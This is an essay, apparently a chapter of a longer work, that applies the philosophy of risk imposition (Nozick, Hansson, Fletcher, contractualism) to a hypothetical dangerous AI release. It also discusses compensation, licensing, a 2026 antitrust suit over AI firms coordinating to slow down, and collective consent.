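In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked how slight a risk has to be before imposing it stops violating a right. He doubted that any threshold could be justified. People who believe in rights think that stealing even a penny or a pin violates them. Since they recognise no minimum size of harm, it would be odd for them to insist on a minimum probability.

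Smith shows how hard it is to set a threshold for permissible risk. Suppose we may impose risks of death below 1 in 500,000. A man playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a bullet in one of its six chambers. The sleeper's risk is 1 in 600,000, so the threshold would allow the man to pull the trigger. With enough revolvers, the risk would fall below any threshold, even one low enough to forbid everyday acts such as making toast.

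A threshold also works badly when a risk falls on many people. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then face a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river, exposing a million people downstream to a 1 in 1 million chance each. If the threshold lies between those figures, only the pond infringes anyone's rights. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

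1 − 0.999999¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In the release case, a developer could likewise avoid the city residents' complaints by spreading the same danger across the world. Many developers who each impose a small risk could also together put one person in serious danger without any of them infringing her rights.

The threshold could be lower for worse harms, so that people may take a greater risk of bruising a stranger than of killing him. That is sensible, but it doesn't help with the river, where the harm to each person is the same as in the pond. A limit on total expected harm would cover both the river and the worldwide release. But it would no longer be an individual's right, because each person's claim would depend on how many others were also in danger.

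Smith would keep a threshold but measure risk by how much special explanation the harm would need. If the loaded chamber comes up, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If making toast kills a neighbour, something out of the ordinary must have happened, such as a gas leak or an electrical fault. By this measure the roulette is equally risky however many revolvers there are. The measure also deals with risks spread over many people, because if harm to someone downstream would need no special explanation, neither would harm to at least one particular person.

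Whether the release infringes rights then depends on where the 1 in 10,000 chance comes from. If one in every 10,000 models trained in a certain way is lethal and nobody can tell which, releasing one of them is like pulling the trigger. If an accident would instead require a theft, a failed filter and a power cut on the same night, the release is more like making toast. But investigators can describe almost any industrial disaster as an unlikely chain of failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that we should expect such chains in systems as complex as a nuclear reactor. A developer could easily make its technology look safer than it is by calling every possible failure abnormal.

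### Paying the victims

Nozick also considered letting people impose risks if they compensate those they harm. He defined full compensation as whatever leaves a victim no worse off than she would have been without the act. As Hayenhjelm sets out the proposal in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, a person may do something risky without the consent of those it endangers, provided she commits beforehand to compensate them fully for any harm. Anyone who could pay for an accident would then be allowed to drive, and nobody would have to stop doing something merely because it might cause harm.

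Nozick himself saw reasons not to apply this to everything, one of which was fear. If the law let people break a stranger's arm as long as they paid for it, everyone would fear attack, but the attackers would compensate only those they hit. He therefore thought a society could prohibit acts that people would fear even if they were sure of full compensation. Most people would presumably fear the destruction of their city even with such a guarantee.

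Fear is an unreliable guide, though. The sleeper felt no fear, and neither would people whose risks a developer kept secret. People also fear some things that are quite safe, and Steigleder asks how anyone could decide which fears are reasonable enough to count.

Nozick's other objection is that full compensation leaves the victim exactly as well off as she was before, so whoever imposes the risk keeps all of the gain. If the developer had to bargain with the residents instead, the residents could demand a share of that gain.

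Deaths are harder to compensate, because no payment can make a dead person as well off as before. If the accident destroyed the city, the developer could pay relatives who lived elsewhere. Its $50 billion in assets would come to $50,000 for each death, or 0.5% of the $10 million at which American regulators value a life. This would cover only a small part of the relatives' own losses. If the accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive compensation or order it, so promising it would cost the developer nothing.

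Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* accordingly proposes a limit based on what people could realistically repair. This seems right for a city, where survivors of a smaller disaster could rebuild homes and schools but a million deaths would leave almost nobody to return. But the limit needs some restriction. Nobody can repair even a single death, so a limit that applied to every possible death would again forbid ordinary activities such as driving.

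### Paying for the risk itself

The developer could instead pay people beforehand for the risk, whether or not an accident follows. McCarthy has suggested that the law should hold people liable for imposing risks, and Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends the idea against Perry's objection that it conflicts with negligence law. In the release case, everyone would still be alive to receive the money, which is a large advantage of paying beforehand.

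It would also be affordable. At $10 million a life, the developer would owe each of the city's million residents $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, or $1 billion in all. Regulators derive the $10 million figure largely from the extra pay that workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs, so it suits small risks better than certain death. But unlike the residents, those workers could refuse the risk by turning the job down.

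If the victims could be anyone in the world, the developer would owe each person 12.5 cents for a 1 in 80 million chance of death. Sending 8 billion payments would cost far more than the $1 billion total being paid out. Compensation for everyday risks would be even harder to organise. American drivers kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year over some 3 trillion miles, so each driver would owe about two cents a mile, divided among all the pedestrians she passed. If she had to pay them before she could drive, she couldn't drive at all, and the problem of paralysis would return. A tax could collect the money much more cheaply, but most of the people who bore a particular risk would never receive anything for it.

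### Whether payment can right a wrong

Even perfect compensation might not answer the resident's complaint. Hayenhjelm distinguishes between the harm someone suffers and the wrong someone does to her. A man who steals a bicycle and later buys the owner a new one has still stolen it. The philosopher Peter Railton objected that on Nozick's proposal, compensation is "nothing but a price" people pay for pursuing their own ends. Hayenhjelm's example is the Bullingdon Club, a student dining society notorious for wrecking restaurants and then paying generously for the damage. Their payments were not a sign of regret, since the members planned to do it again.

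Hayenhjelm contrasts the club with a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers its owner all her seashells. The shells are worth far less than the gramophone, but offering them shows that the child is sorry. Hayenhjelm thinks this kind of compensation can right a wrong, even without a spoken apology, if an informed observer would consider it worthy of forgiveness.

A developer can't offer such compensation in advance, because it would have to regret a release it was still preparing to make. A company that releases a new model every few months can also hardly show that it intends never to release another. Hayenhjelm concludes that compensation cannot justify imposing a risk, though it can persuade people to accept one or spread the burdens more evenly. For instance, people who live beside a nuclear plant might receive extra money because they face more danger than others who use its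 electricity.

Her conclusion follows only if the release would wrong people. A defender of Nozick's proposal could say that a risk with guaranteed full compensation wrongs nobody, so there is nothing to apologise for. That is plausible for a scratched car but not for the release, because nobody could guarantee full compensation.

### A right that can give way

McCarthy accepts that imposing any risk infringes a right but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. A dying man may take a stranger's medicine without asking if that is the only way to save his life. Likewise, people may impose a risk if their reasons are strong enough. Smith replies that wanting toast is a weak reason to infringe anyone's rights, and that rights that can be overridden for it aren't worth much.

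McCarthy also has to explain why Russian roulette with 100,000 revolvers is worse than making toast. He suggests the difference is that the roulette player intends to impose the risk. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who will get a slice of toast if he plays the game on his neighbour. The man wants only the toast, but it is still wrong for him to pull the trigger. Developers rarely want to endanger anyone either, so their good intentions don't settle whether they may put people at risk.

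The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, has a better answer to the objection about toast. He also thinks that everyone has a right against risk that must often give way, and he calls the question of when it gives way the exemption problem. Part of his solution is that people exchange risks. One person may endanger another by driving, and the other may do the same to her in return. People can also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

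On this view, the risk that cooking poses to a neighbour is acceptable because the neighbour cooks too, and both are better off on a street where people may cook than on one where they may not. This doesn't require weighing the value of one person's toast against the neighbour's life. Playing Russian roulette on one's housemates fails the test even if they all do it to one another, because none of them gains from it.

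The release case differs from cooking because few of the city's residents could ever endanger the developer as it endangers them, so they would have to receive benefits in return. At the price used above, the release would have to be worth more than $1,000 to each resident. A large total benefit wouldn't be enough if it went mostly to people elsewhere, which is the main difference between Hansson's test and cost-benefit analysis.

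Whether the benefits of a release justify its risk to residents depends largely on what they would get otherwise. Suppose the release is worth $1,500 to each resident. After accounting for the risk, each is $500 better off than with no release. But the $200 million precaution would halve the risk at a cost of $200 per resident, and the lower risk would be worth another $500 to each. Even if the residents paid for the precaution themselves, it would leave each of them $300 better off. A developer that skipped it could say that everyone had gained, but it would have exposed them to danger they had no reason to bear. Hayenhjelm lists imposing a needlessly high risk to save money on safety as a wrong in itself, done to everyone exposed, whether or not an accident follows.

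Hansson presents exchange as only part of the solution, and it can permit too much. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence would raise people's life expectancy even at a high risk of extinction, launching it might count as being to nearly everyone's advantage. Hansson could answer that one enormous gamble isn't a social system of exchange, since nobody would be left to correct the terms if it went badly.

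### What the right would require of developers

Steigleder weighs people's right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason against their right to act, which they could not exercise if every risk were forbidden. Banning some activities altogether would take away too much freedom, while generally permitting others would leave people too insecure. Cooking clearly belongs in the first group. Releasing a technology that could kill a million people belongs in the second, since only a few companies want to do it and a ban would change little in everyone else's daily life.

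That supports requiring developers to get permission beforehand. A developer infringes the right when it exposes people to the danger, so a court that acts only after an accident is too late to prevent the infringement, even if it can award full damages. A bystander may stop the roulette player before he fires, and a licensing body could stop a developer without using force. It would have to ask whether the risk was necessary and whether those exposed stood to gain, as well as whether total benefits exceeded total harm. A model could also endanger strangers while its developer uses it internally, so a law like the SAFE AI Act, which would require tests before internal use, protects the right better than a licence that covers only release.

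Compulsory insurance has a smaller role. It makes a developer's promise to compensate credible for accidents that leave survivors and cost no more than the insurer can pay. A developer that can't get this insurance shouldn't impose even those risks, but an insured developer still needs a sufficient reason to put people in danger. Publishing safety rules does even less, because telling people about a risk doesn't entitle anyone to impose it.

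The case for prohibition is strongest when the possible harm is irreparable and the people exposed would be reasonably safe without the technology. An untested vaccine in a deadly epidemic fails the second condition, because people are also in danger without it. For the city, the right supports a ban above some probability of harm, but none of these philosophers shows what that probability should be. Regulators would have to take a figure from elsewhere, such as the British ceiling on risk to the public. The risk in the release case is exactly at that ceiling.

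A ban also disadvantages the developer, and Nozick thought that those who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation. In his example, if people stop someone with epilepsy from driving to make themselves safer, they should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary part of life that everyone else may continue. He didn't extend this to Russian roulette, which isn't an ordinary activity. Releasing something that could destroy a city isn't one either, so on his principle the residents could refuse without owing the developer anything.

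## Fairness in who bears the risk and who gains

Hansson's idea that people may exchange risks on fair terms has an older counterpart in accident law. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that people must put up with the risks they all impose on one another, but that someone injured by a greater or different risk has a right to compensation. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything for a collision unless one flew carelessly. A homeowner poses no danger to the aircraft overhead, so if one crashes into her house, the aircraft's owner should compensate her even if the pilot did nothing wrong.

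Fletcher thought this principle explained why courts apply strict liability to some activities and not others. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, the mill owner built his reservoir in coal-mining country, where his neighbours exposed him to no similar risk. On this view, he should have won if he had built it among other mills with reservoirs of their own. Likewise, the law makes people pay for any injury their wild animals cause, but not for every injury their pets cause. Most people have pets, children or friends who slightly endanger the neighbours, and these risks roughly cancel out.

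The principle also covers negligence, because a careless driver exposes others to more risk than the similar risks ordinary drivers impose on one another. Fletcher contrasts this approach with the Hand formula, under which the victims of a useful activity may have to bear their own losses. He asks why people hit by streetcars should bear those losses so that passengers can have cheaper fares.

### One-sided risks

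In the release case, the people of the city do not endanger the developer nearly as much as the developer endangers them. Under Fletcher's principle, they have a right to compensation for any harm, however careful the developer was. Two AI developers are more like the two pilots. If both companies ran similar agents and one company's agent damaged the other's computers, the victim would have to show that the other company was careless to be compensated.

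Fletcher admits it can be hard to say which risks match. He asks whether everyone in a farming district has to spray crops from the air before the risk counts as mutual, or whether half of them is enough. He also asks whether the risk of playing baseball in the street offsets the risk of hunting quail in the woods. AI raises the same difficulty, because millions of people now use AI agents that could harm others. A developer might argue that its customers belong to a community of shared risk, but someone who delegates her email to an agent doesn't impose a risk comparable to that of training a frontier model.

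A developer might also plead ignorance. Fletcher would excuse people who could not have known of a danger. He cites a Utah case in which blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have anticipated this. AI developers have a weaker excuse because they know that new models have surprised their makers before, even if they may not know what a particular one will do.

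Fletcher's principle allows one-sided risks. He thought society often needs them, and he regarded compensation as a substitute for the equal security the victims had lost. But the developer in the release case could pay for only a tiny fraction of the damage. The residents would have a right to compensation that nobody could provide, so Fletcher's reason for allowing the activity would no longer apply.

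The principle explains less of the law than Fletcher hoped. Simons (2009) quotes the third Restatement's admission that there is no single theory of strict liability. Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, offers an economic model in which the right rule depends both on how far people exchange risks and on how far an activity benefits outsiders. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to care whether a risk is mutual. He argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it.

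A dam that protects the town below it from floods shows why Slavny may be right. The dam's builders endanger the townspeople, who impose no comparable risk on them, but the townspeople also gain the most from the dam. It would be odd to treat this dam like one that powers a distant factory. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, similarly thinks fairness in accident law is mainly about dividing the burdens and benefits of risky activities. All these views favour the people at risk when a developer could hold back its product and would keep much of the profit. They differ when the people at risk gain a lot from the product, as the users of a medical AI system might.

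### Before or after

Contractualists use a more general test of fairness. They ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the activity. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out two rules for applying the test. The first is that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people never add up to a large one. The second is that it is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob can reasonably reject a principle that allows it, because none of the ten million has nearly as much at stake as he does.

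The test is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses an example by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. Only you can remove it, but you would catch pneumonia from the bad weather. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you.

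If we judge complaints ex ante, by the risk each person faces, each labourer has a 1% chance of a harm of size 10, so his complaint is 0.1. Your complaint about having to get up and remove the mine has size 1, so you may stay in bed. If we judge complaints ex post, by the harm that results, one labourer will have a complaint of size 10, so you must remove the mine. Reibetanz Moreau thinks it makes no moral difference that nobody yet knows which labourer it will be.

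Like Frick, the philosopher Aaron James judges ex ante. In his example, letting ambulances ignore traffic rules puts everyone at slightly greater risk of being run over, but each person accepts this because she may need an ambulance herself. Frick defends choosing the riskier vaccine by considering a single child. A doctor who cared only about her would choose it too. The same is true of every other child, so it is hard to see why the doctor should choose differently because there are a million of them.

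Sune Holm, Rüger and Reibetanz Moreau take the ex post view. T. M. Scanlon, who developed this kind of contractualism, at first held it too but later favoured the ex ante view.

### One city or the whole world

If a life is valued at $10 million, the risk in the release case costs each resident $1,000 when the victims would all live in one city (a 1 in 10,000 chance of death), and each person in the world 12.5 cents when the victims could be anyone (a 1 in 80 million chance). Suppose the release would be worth $100 to each of the world's 8 billion people, leaving aside the developer's profits. Contractualists would compare the burdens themselves rather than their prices, but the prices make the pattern easier to see.

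Anyone who compares totals would approve both variants, since the benefits are $800 billion and the expected harm is $1 billion. An ex ante contractualist would approve only the second, in which the victims could be anyone, because every person on Earth would then be better off with the release. In the first, each resident of the city would be $900 worse off on balance, while a ban would cost anyone else only $100, and the contractualist does not add those $100 losses together.

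The right answer for an ex post contractualist is less clear, because probably nobody will die. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it, and here the chance that anyone will die is 1 in 10,000. He allows that ex post contractualists may discount complaints about less likely harms, though they disagree about how. One way is to multiply the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be any victims, which gives 1/10,000 × $10 million, or $1,000, in both variants.

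| How to judge the release | Victims in one city | Victims anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compare totals | Permitted ($800 billion against $1 billion) | Permitted ($800 billion against $1 billion) |
| Ex ante contractualism | Forbidden (a resident loses $900, others would lose $100) | Permitted (everyone gains about $99.88) |
| Ex post contractualism, discounted by the chance of any victims | Forbidden ($1,000 against $100) | Forbidden ($1,000 against $100) |

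The ex ante view strongly protects the residents of a single city, which seems right if they would bear all the danger for the same $100 as everyone else. But it also gives developers a reason not to find out who is in danger. Suppose the accident would destroy one particular city and nobody has worked out which. Each person's chance of death is then 1 in 80 million, and the release is acceptable. If an engineer identifies the city, the release becomes unacceptable, so the developer would do better to keep her from looking. Frick's partial answer is that there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend on finding out. He would let doctors use a vaccine that is certain to fail for some unidentified children if a test to find them would be very expensive. This implies that a developer that could cheaply learn who was in danger would have to do so.

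The ex post view also has a strange result. Because contractualists don't add different people's complaints together, an accident that killed one person would count as heavily against the release as one that killed a million. Contractualists can use numbers to break ties between equally strong complaints, but there is no tie here, because the complaint on the other side is only about losing $100.

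### Certain deaths and grounded aircraft

The usual objection to the ex ante view is that it allows people to sacrifice someone as long as they don't know whom. Rüger imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and the rest of extra-heavy glass. The villain makes you choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, slightly but permanently disfiguring the people in them. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist tell you to save her, since each of the others has far less to lose.

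Now suppose the boxes are opaque. If a healthy life counts as 10, a disfigured one as 9.5 and death as 0, a shot at the ordinary box leaves each hostage with an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or 9.62. Shots at the other boxes leave each with 9.52. Every hostage therefore has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the ordinary box, so on the ex ante view you should let him. Rüger thinks this is just the kind of sacrifice that contractualism was meant to rule out.

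Scanlon originally worried about a rule that would choose a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Almost everyone would gain from the discoveries, so each person might favour the rule beforehand. Frick can answer this case by requiring every step to be justifiable when someone takes it. By the time the doctors start the experiment, they know whom they are hurting, and that person can object with full force. Likewise, a developer that learned during an accident which city was in danger would have to do whatever it could to stop the accident. But this requirement doesn't help the hostage, because nobody learns who she is until she is dead.

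Frick also concedes that his view sometimes gives too much weight to one identified person. Suppose a mine's owner can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on making the mine safer for 1,000 others, cutting each one's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Jones has the strongest complaint, but if the owner saves him, about 20 more of the others would be expected to die. Frick thinks the owner should let Jones die, and would appeal to people's total well-being to explain why. Rüger objects that if contractualists do this whenever their theory gives the wrong answer, little of the theory remains.

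The ex post view seems to forbid too much. In Endörfer's main example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a 1 in a million chance over a lifetime of being severely injured by falling debris, so about ten people will be injured, and at least one almost certainly will be. That person's complaint is much stronger than the complaint of a passenger who has to take the train because flying is banned. The ex post view would therefore rule out flying and many other ordinary activities that are almost certain to injure somebody eventually.

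If the debris killed its victims, the flights would cause about ten deaths and the release 100 in expectation. Yet under Endörfer's threshold, the deaths under the flight paths would be foreseeable and those from the release would not. This is hard to defend as a rule for developers, because their worst accidents are rare and enormous. Treating the release as one of many would help. Contractualists test general principles, and if a principle allowed every release with this level of risk, the chance of at least one such accident over 30,000 releases would be about 95%. But the verdict would depend on how many future releases they decided to count.

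Some philosophers have looked for a position between the two. Suikkanen would judge ex post but count the risks people have lived under as well as the harms they suffer, so residents of the city could complain about the release even if nothing went wrong. Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount complaints only for objective chance, not for mere ignorance, so not knowing who is in the ordinary glass box would no longer weaken that person's complaint. But this view is hard to apply to a new technology if its design already determines whether the accident will happen and nobody can tell. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, adds that people differ in how much risk they will accept, so one resident might reasonably reject a threshold that suits another.

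### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Endörfer's own objection to the ex ante view concerns compensation. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling debris. An airline could promise $500,000 to everyone who suffers such an injury, or pay 50 cents in advance to each person under the flight paths and nothing afterwards. If the chance of injury is 1 in a million, both offers have an expected value of 50 cents per person. If the airline raised the advance payment to $1, anyone who cared only about expected value would prefer it. So an ex ante contractualist could not object when the airline told Jeb that it had already paid him, which Endörfer finds callous.

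One reply is that people would still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer points out that if this duty requires enough help to make up for the harm to his arm, the ex post view would also permit flying, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the duty covers only a trip to the hospital, Jeb remains far worse off than he needed to be.

Another reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, while compensating ten victims would cost about $5 million. But many people accept tiny risks in return for slightly higher wages or lower insurance premiums, and might settle for a few dollars, so the objection does not depend on the payment being as large as $10,000.

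Endörfer thinks the ex post view handles Jeb better, and that compensation makes the view less restrictive. If the airline fully compensates everyone the debris injures, no victim has a stronger complaint than the passengers do, and the flights may continue. Compensation can't do this when the victims would die, so Endörfer accepts that airlines perhaps shouldn't fly over homes.

His argument counts against a developer that paid each resident of the city $1,000 for the risk and then refused to help the injured survivors of an accident. A fair scheme would also have to set aside money for those survivors. But his argument can't show that a release is fair to the people who might die from it.

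### A harm that would kill everyone

Now suppose the accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people, including the developer's staff. The difference between the two kinds of contractualism largely disappears, because each person's risk of dying is the same as the risk that anyone dies. Comparing totals also gives the same result as comparing individuals. If the release is worth $100 to each person and the risk costs each $1,000, the totals are $800 billion and $8 trillion, and the release is unacceptable under every method. It becomes acceptable under every method if it is worth $1,500 to each person.

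Fletcher described the underlying right as a right to the most security compatible with the same security for everyone else. In this case people are equally secure, but they could all be more secure without the release. They can object that the release is dangerous, which is the safety argument again, but not that others are safer than they are. Equal exposure doesn't make the risk mutual, though, because a farmer in Bolivia bears a danger that the developer created and has created none for the developer.

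The gains will also be unequal. If the release makes a founder a billionaire and is worth $50 to the farmer, the farmer is $950 worse off on balance. The developer could in principle make up the difference, but paying $950 to everyone in the world would cost $7.6 trillion. Taxes on AI profits could cover part of this over time, but only if governments sent much of the money abroad.

The same chance of death can be a greater burden for some people than for others. A child might lose 80 years of life, while her great-grandmother might lose five. Bostrom argues that older people may also have more to gain from faster medical progress. Releasing a technology sooner might therefore favour the old, although a successful release could eventually give the young far more.

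Arguments about fairness are hardest to apply to people not yet born. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska asks whether you should fire a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at a person in front of you, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The chance of killing somebody is the same. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person in front of you certainly exists and you owe them a justification, whereas if the box is empty, there is nobody in it to whom you owe one.

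If an accident caused human extinction, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so under contractualism they would have no complaint. If it instead poisoned the Earth but left some survivors, later generations would exist and could complain, even though most people would consider extinction worse. The better conclusion is that extinction is bad for some reason other than unfairness, such as the value of the lives it would prevent.

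Even if the gains were equal and nobody cared about later generations, the public could still object that a few people at the developer had made the choice for everybody else. Sharing the danger doesn't give those few a better right to do that, just as it doesn't give the driver in Häggström's taxi example a better right to choose for the passenger.

### Large firms and small ones

Rules for developers can also be unfair to the developers themselves. An audit that costs $10 million is 0.02% of the assets of a company with $50 billion, but 20% of those of a start-up with $50 million. This is one reason California and New York put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate only the developers that spend the most.

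From a bystander's point of view, such exemptions are arbitrary. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people is equally dangerous whoever releases it, and a small company is even less able to compensate the victims. Fletcher's principle is based on how much risk a developer creates, regardless of the developer's size. Governments could apply the same standard to every dangerous model and charge for the audits in proportion to revenue, so that small developers pay less but aren't free to take larger risks.

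A careful developer may complain that others exploit its restraint. Suppose two developers would earn $9 billion each if both waited for more safety work, and $7 billion each if both released immediately. If only one waited, it would earn $4 billion and its competitor $12 billion. Each earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both waited than if both released. The developer that waits also pays for safety that benefits its competitor and everyone else.

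That complaint against the competitor is fair, but it doesn't excuse the developer's conduct towards the public. A driver can't justify speeding by pointing out that other drivers speed and arrive first. The complaint does support creating a way for competitors to hold back together.

### The lawsuit over slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis said publicly the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged offence as a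 public agreement to restrain competition. The subscribers want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services, and say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading companies described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. The subscribers see this as evidence of early coordination, but it also describes the two developers' problem fairly exactly.

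The subscribers' complaint is about a private agreement between the companies. They do not object to a company that slows down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts have long protected companies that jointly ask for new laws. The subscribers will have to prove that there was a private agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea in public may not have promised one another anything, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own.

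An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies could argue that an agreement on safety tests differs from one on prices, but a promise to improve products more slowly restricts competition more directly than a shared test does.

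As a matter of fairness, the subscribers' loss is small. If a six-week delay made a $20-a-month subscription worthless, each subscriber would lose less than $30. If the same delay prevented a release that endangered one city, it would spare every resident a risk valued at $1,000. But if the same total risk were spread across the world, the delay would spare each person a risk valued at only 12.5 cents, and an ex ante contractualist would have to side with the subscribers.

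The subscribers' argument for distrusting the companies is stronger. Competitors who meet to discuss safety could also agree to spend less on research or to keep newcomers out, and customers would find it hard to tell. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety. He and Amodei seem to agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether the companies building it can be trusted to decide among themselves how to respond.

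Amodei foresaw the legal difficulty. Huamani reports that he suggested the government could mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them with a narrow antitrust waiver, and that Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Regulators could instead issue guidance on what AI companies may discuss with one another. That might be enough for companies that only want to share test results or warn competitors about a newly discovered danger. It would protect companies much less if they agreed on how long to delay their next models, because private plaintiffs can sue even when regulators approve.

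A waiver would also leave the agreement voluntary. Any company that stayed out could take customers from those that joined, and the public would have no part in setting the terms. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer in the country would avoid both problems. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for such a law.

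## Collective consent and who can give it

When a legislature sets one rule for every developer, the public takes part in the decision, at least indirectly. It is less clear whether that amounts to consent, because the standard example of consent is a patient deciding about her own body.

Doctors long assumed that they knew best, and medicine only gradually came to require them to ask. In research, the requirement gained force after Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. A patient gives informed consent to a treatment under these conditions:

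- Her doctor has told her what it involves, including the main risks and the alternatives.
- She understands this and is capable of making the decision.
- Nobody is forcing or manipulating her.
- She actually agrees, and can change her mind for as long as it is possible to stop.

Consent matters even when the doctor is right. If a surgeon notices a suspicious growth during a knee operation and removes it when he could have waited and asked, he may do the patient good, but he has still made a decision that belonged to the patient.

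In the release case, the developer could tell each of the city's residents about the 1 in 10,000 risk, and most would understand it. But a resident who refused would still face the risk unless her refusal stopped the release for everybody, whereas a patient who refuses an operation avoids its risks.

### The veto dilemma

Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) considers whether the medical rule of informed consent could cover projects that affect many people. Häggström describes the dilemma Hansson found. If everyone at risk has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead, but without one, some people bear risks they haven't agreed to. Hansson thinks nobody should call a process without a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

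Vetoes would block almost everything even if people were very agreeable. Suppose each of the city's million residents is 99.999% likely to accept the release, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is

0.99999¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. A resident who didn't mind the risk could also hold out for a large share of the developer's profits. And a veto helps only those who want to stop something. A patient who will die without the new technology never consented to the delay, but she can't use a veto to bring the release forward.

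Häggström accepts that medical consent is a poor model for engineering on this scale, but he thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He argues that their plans would upset every part of the labour market and transform society even if nothing goes badly wrong. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters knew a good deal about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met.

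Collective consent differs from the patient's consent because a resident who votes against the release and loses hasn't agreed to it. At most, she has had an equal part in a decision that her fellow citizens had a right to make together. That right to decide for others, called legitimacy, needs its own defence. The usual defence is that people who share a city or a country have to settle some questions jointly, and that someone who loses a vote can campaign to reverse the result.

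### Substitutes for everyone's agreement

Political philosophers and governments have proposed several substitutes for asking each person for consent. These substitutes differ in whom they include, how much those people have to know, and whether anyone can withdraw.

| Substitute | Who is included | What they must know | How they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit consent | Anyone who stays or uses the product | That staying or using it counts as agreeing | By leaving, if they can |
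| Hypothetical consent | Everyone, but only in imagination | Whatever the theorist supposes | They can't |
| Vote by representatives | Citizens of one town or country | Enough to judge their representatives | By electing people who will repeal the law |
| Referendum | Voters who turn out | The question and the main arguments | By holding another vote |
| Citizens' panel | A few chosen residents | The evidence, after long hearings | By reconvening the panel |
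| Social licence | Anyone able to make trouble for the developer | Nothing in particular | At any time, by protest or boycott |

John Locke thought that a person who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A developer would face a similar objection if it argued that its customers have accepted the risks of its AI models. People who never used the models have done nothing that could count as accepting the risks, and a customer who stops using them is in just as much danger as before. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare how AI is governed with five theories of political authority, from Thomas Hobbes's to Robert Nozick's, and find that it falls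 short of all of them.

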